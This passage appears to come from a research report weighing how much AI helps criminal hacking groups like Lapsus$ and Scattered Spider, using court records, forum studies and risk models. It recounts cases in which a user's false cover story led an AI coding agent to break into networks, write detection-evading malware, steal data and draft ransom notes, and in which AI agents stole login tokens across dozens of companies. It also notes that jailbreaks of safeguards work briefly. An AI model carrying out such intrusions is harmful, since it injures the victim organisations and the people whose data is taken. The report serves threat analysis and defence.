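The judge called the offending highly sophisticated and well planned, referred to "sophisticated software" as well as social engineering, and credited Flowers with a "very sophisticated knowledge" of hacking. This is the clearest judicial statement against the low-skill label, but it has limits as evidence. The judge was assessing blame, and planning and expertise count against a defendant. Because the pair pleaded guilty, no trial tested the technical details. He also said that they had acted with "others unknown", so unidentified people may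 have supplied some of the skill.

Advertisements from 2022 suggest that the group needed outside help with some technical work. In June, someone posting as RocketAce, an account Krebs on Security links to Jubair, claimed on a Russian-language forum to have access to a telecommunications company's network. The poster offered to pay someone who knew how to get from there to the server that controls all the company's logins. In November, another of Jubair's alleged accounts was used to recruit malware developers with at least three years' experience.

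These posts are some evidence against the claim that technical skill does not limit such attacks. The writer already had a way into a large company, which social engineering can provide, and was looking for someone who could exploit it. He could try to hire that person, which supports the view that criminals can buy skill, but a search takes time and may fail. Technical help from AI would have been most useful to him at this point, after the break-in.

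Tyler Buchanan's case concerns an earlier and simpler kind of attack. In November 2026 a US court sentenced the 24-year-old Scot to six years in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison* (2026), he and his partners sent companies' employees hundreds of text messages with links to fake login pages. They used what they stole from at least a dozen companies to take more than $11.6 million in cryptocurrency from individuals. Krebs on Security describes a 2022 campaign of this type in which the fake pages forwarded each password and one-time code immediately, so the attackers could log in before the code expired. That campaign led to intrusions at more than 130 organisations.

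Martin (2026), in *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*, writes that the charges against Buchanan and his four co-defendants included the attack on MGM. The Justice Department's dates do not support this, since the conspiracy Buchanan admitted ended in April 2023, five months before MGM detected its intruders. Flowers and Jubair have not been convicted over the casinos either. According to *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs on Security, 2026), unnamed sources said Flowers gave the anonymous press interviews after the casino attacks, but this would not prove that he took part in the break-ins.

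### A thousand members or a few leaders

The FBI's estimate of 1,000 members and the security companies' estimate of two to four leaders can both be right. Uren reports that Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon describes the leaders as project managers who coordinate access brokers, ransomware affiliates and negotiators. The estimates still lead to different predictions about arrests. If the work depends on four people, arresting them should nearly stop it, whereas a community of a thousand should replace them.

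The evidence that arrests slow the group is mixed. Uren notes that the group slowed down in 2024, around the time police arrested five people, but calls the evidence for a link circumstantial. Arrests are also a weak test of how removing members would affect the group, because the suspects returned. British prosecutors said that police had detained or searched both Flowers and Jubair several times and that each time they were back in The Com within a day. Flowers was already on bail over ransomware attacks on American companies when he attacked TfL.

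Intel 471, a company that tracks individual criminals, accepts that the two were among the most important people involved but doubts that they were irreplaceable. It says dozens of others in the same communities have adopted Scattered Spider's methods. It also says Jubair groomed other minors and encouraged them to carry out intrusions, although his lawyers presented him as a boy whom older criminals had groomed. If Intel 471 is right, a few people hold most of the skill at any given time but can teach it to others, and the number of capable attackers can grow without AI, as fast as teenagers train one another.

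Attacks on British retailers in spring 2025, including Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods, suggest that the pattern lasted. Marks & Spencer told investors that May that it expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit before insurance and other savings, several times MGM's loss. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit body that assesses major cyber events, estimated the combined cost of the Marks & Spencer and Co-op attacks at £270 million to £440 million. Police arrested Flowers and Jubair in connection with the retail attacks, according to Krebs on Security. The court that sentenced them heard that their gang had targeted Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, but their convictions do not cover those attacks. Depending on whether the two took part, either a few people were still behind much of the damage almost two years after the casino attacks, or others had learned to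 do the same thing at least as destructively.

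## What studies and incidents show about how much AI adds

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much AI's effect depends on which part of an attack it improves.

Suppose that crews of this kind make 1,000 attempts a year. They get in 80 percent of the time, take control of important accounts in 25 percent of those break-ins, and cause a $5 million loss in 10 percent of the cases where they have control. That makes 800 break-ins, 200 takeovers and 20 costly attacks. Now let AI change one number at a time:

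| Change (all figures invented) | Costly attacks | Yearly losses |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | $100 million |
| Entry rises from 80% to 96% | 24 | $120 million |
| Attempts double to 2,000 | 40 | $200 million |
| Control rises from 25% to 75% | 60 | $300 million |

AI that made entry nearly certain would add only a fifth to the losses if the crews already got in most of the time, but it would multiply losses by twelve if they got in only 8 percent of the time. The true rate for Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider is unknown. Improvements also compound, so AI that doubled the number of attempts and tripled how often the crews gained control would raise losses sixfold, to $600 million.

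### Estimates from a risk model

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 report led by the research group SaferAI, estimates the yearly damage from each of nine kinds of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. It compares attackers who have no AI with attackers who have unrestricted use of the best AI of autumn 2025.

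Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most in simple phishing, the scenario with the least skilled attackers, because AI can research targets and write personalized messages to them. Beyond that, the researchers found no clear link between attackers' skill and how much AI helped them. None of the four factors alone explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

The ransomware results are the most directly relevant to Scattered Spider. With AI, more attackers targeted small companies and more of them succeeded, but the numbers for large companies barely changed, and expected losses at large companies fell. Taken at face value, this would mean that the AI of 2025 did little to help groups that target large companies.

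However, the inputs are estimates, and most of them came from a language model. Nine human experts, out of 43 invited, estimated AI's effect in one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the humans expected much larger increases in harm than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The fall in losses at large companies is partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave ranges that were too narrow to include rare, very expensive attacks. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

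### What criminals write about AI

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for keywords related to AI. They found 97,895 discussion threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and read about 3,200 of them closely.

The researchers found that novices gained little from AI. Chatbots marketed for crime, such as WormGPT, attracted great interest but hardly any reports of success, and the apparent developers of one admitted it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT. Scripts written by other people were more useful to beginners. People who could already program saved some time, mostly on ordinary code. AI made more difference to spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which earn little per victim and so depend on volume.

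Hughes and colleagues later added data up to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. From January 2026, forum members started using Claude for programming in large numbers, as legitimate developers did. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it, and many people who finished a project complained that they could not make money from it. The finding about novices therefore still held after better coding tools arrived, at least on these forums and up to that July.

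Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a large dark web forum. They searched about 373,000 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026 for 32 AI-related expressions and found 1,102 matches, or 0.3 percent of the content. They sorted the communities into stages of fraud, from acquiring tools to laundering the proceeds. By their counts, 97 percent of the AI mentions fell in the three preparatory stages, although they write 86 percent in the text. The communities devoted to attacking banks and laundering money had eight mentions in total.

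The preparatory communities also produced 91 percent of all the content, so that concentration is less striking than it looks. The hacking community is the exception, with 62 percent of the AI mentions but under 18 percent of the content. Word counts also cannot show whether anyone who mentioned ChatGPT used it in a crime.

Both studies measure what criminals say, and successful ones may have good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that real gains would have led to a trade in guides and tools, and that they saw very little of this. Their argument is good for open forums but weaker for Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider. The researchers could not see into closed groups, and they accept that some communities may have moved to Telegram and Discord. They also write that their data offer little insight into AI-assisted deception of companies, in which both groups specialise.

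People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI to make them faster but took 19 percent longer with it. A better test is to give novices comparable hacking tasks with and without AI. Meta did this in 2024 with 62 volunteers, half of them novices, and found no significant benefit from its Llama 3 model. That result is now mainly of historical interest because the volunteers could only consult a chatbot, whereas current AI agents can run the commands themselves. The most useful test today would be to give novices a working password for an unfamiliar company network. The forum user RocketAce was in that position in 2022 and was looking for paid help.

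### AI in actual break-ins

AI companies can observe misuse more directly because they can see what their users ask for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these users, 69 percent used Claude to prepare for attacks by developing tools, usually malware. Only 6.5 percent used it to move from one system to another inside a victim's network.

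That small group had the highest risk scores. Anthropic scores each account on the threat the user poses, Claude's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but Guru and colleagues also saw more users of low and moderate skill turn to Claude during live operations. A user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. The score measures how worrying the misuse was and does not predict whether an attack will work, so the weak correlation does not show that unskilled users succeeded as often as skilled ones.

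*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to attack 17 organisations in one month in early 2025. He gave the agent his preferences and a false cover story. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems, broke into networks, collected passwords, wrote malware designed to avoid detection, stole data and drafted ransom notes demanding up to $500,000.

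The case comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). According to passages quoted in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), Claude also helped decide which data to steal and analyzed the victims' finances to set the ransoms. Lapsus$ was bad at this part of the work. The man was still closely involved in directing the attacks, and nobody knows how far he would have got without Claude.

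In a second case that year, a low-skill criminal used Claude to build ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200 a package, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Foils AI-Powered Cybercrime Spree*. AI replaced a programmer here, which is impressive, but criminals could already rent ransomware from LockBit and its competitors. For attackers, this somewhat lowers the price of a part of the job that was already easy to buy.

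The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) go further. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist, working alone, attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, running Claude for a month on access keys stolen from paying customers. Claude helped him write and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and he used it to make himself an administrator on at least four sites. Lapsus$ apparently never developed an attack of this kind. He also took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. Anthropic does not establish how skilled he was, but he had built his own tool for finding exposed keys, which suggests that he was not a beginner.

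These cases all come from Anthropic's own investigations, and they are good evidence that AI can do this work but poor evidence of how often it does. The company can see requests that victims and police usually cannot, but only those sent to its own models, and it says it chose the most notable cases over typical ones. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it catches people who abuse them. Hughes and colleagues similarly object that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend in their reports.

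### AI use around Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider

Lapsus$ had apparently become inactive by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Scattered Spider's casino attacks came well before the AI agents described above. Much of the two groups' record is therefore a useful baseline for what such crews can do without AI.

The closest evidence of AI use concerns ShinyHunters, the third group in the name Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic shut out several users it suspects of being ShinyHunters affiliates. One broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the same user also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens covering over 40 companies. Such tokens can open an account without its password. AI agents did nearly all the work. In another intrusion, an attacker went from one stolen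 developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

These attackers used AI at the stage the worked example calls "taking control". Anthropic adds that the person in charge often may not understand the victim's systems and leaves the details to the AI. This is the best available sign that AI can supply the skills for working inside a network that earlier crews had to learn or hire people for. The size of the gain is unknown, because ShinyHunters was already stealing very large databases and nobody can say how the same people would have done without AI.

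There is much less evidence on phone deception. Anthropic lists it among the affiliates' methods but does not say that AI made the calls, and most of the intrusions began with stolen credentials. Hughes and colleagues found that forum discussion of cloned voices mostly repeated news stories, though one user who sold sexual content claimed to answer customers in a cloned voice in real time. If that is true, individual fraudsters can use the technique, but a help desk that asks for an employee's details is harder to fool than a customer who wants to believe the voice is real.

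### Three views of marginal uplift

Hughes and colleagues come closest to the view that AI adds little where attackers can already buy skill. Their main advice to governments and industry is "don't panic", because most cybercrime already runs on ready-made tools and depends more on organisation than on programming. This fits the parts of an attack that Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider could buy, such as passwords and ransomware. It is less true of the middle of an attack, when intruders have to find their way through an unfamiliar network. Many LockBit affiliates went unpaid, which suggests that renting tools did not give everyone the ability to use them profitably. AI that guides a person through the network may provide an ability that attackers could not reliably buy.

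Others expect AI to multiply the number of capable groups. Vakaris Noreika of the security company Nord Security told Communications of the ACM that novices benefit most because they start from nothing. Novices' complaints on the forums count against this, but the forums include the many people who tried AI and got nowhere, whereas Anthropic's sample consists of people whose misuse was serious enough to get them banned, so the two sources may disagree less than they seem to. Even a low success rate could matter a great deal. If The Com had 5,000 members, to take an invented figure, and AI made one in a hundred of them a competent intruder, that would produce 50 competent intruders in a scene where researchers think two to four people direct Scattered Spider's work.

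Technical help might not be enough for those 50 people. Kevin Surace, who runs the software-testing company Appvance, argued in Communications of the ACM that AI lacks a grasp of social cues and of how organisations work, both of which a good caller needs. AI companies' safeguards are another obstacle, and Hughes and colleagues found that since late 2024 most ways around them have worked for only a few days or a week. They also suggest that AI could increase the number of criminals even without training novices, if it puts skilled programmers out of work and some of them turn to crime.

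Another view is that AI matters most for attacks more advanced than the ones these groups carried out. Jackson and colleagues collected the thresholds at which AI companies consider a model dangerous, and several describe abilities that Lapsus$ never showed. Amazon's threshold, for example, is a model that would let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new software flaws and automate their use. If this view is right, the history of two groups that relied on phone calls and known flaws cannot show how large the danger from AI is.

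There is some evidence that AI is narrowing the skill gap between state hackers and lone criminals. Anthropic describes an espionage operation in China whose members included two undergraduates, one a former intern at a security company. One of the group's automated systems searched network equipment for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. CyberScoop summarised Anthropic's findings as showing that state hackers no longer have a skill advantage over lone criminals.

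Sceptics reply that finding new flaws is only part of a serious attack. Ersin Uzun, a cybersecurity researcher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, told Communications of the ACM that attacks on industrial control systems need detailed knowledge of the specific site, which AI tools may not have. The most famous case of AI-run espionage is also disputed. Jackson and colleagues repeat Anthropic's finding that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in 2025, while Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal that points to a high failure rate.

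Some of the companies' thresholds are also much closer to what Scattered Spider already does. One Meta threshold is the fully automated takeover of a well-protected company, with up-to-date software and multi-factor authentication, either very quickly or for much less than criminals now charge for such services. Scattered Spider has broken into large companies that used multi-factor authentication, with people making the phone calls. A model that crossed Meta's threshold would mainly increase the number of others who could afford to do the same.
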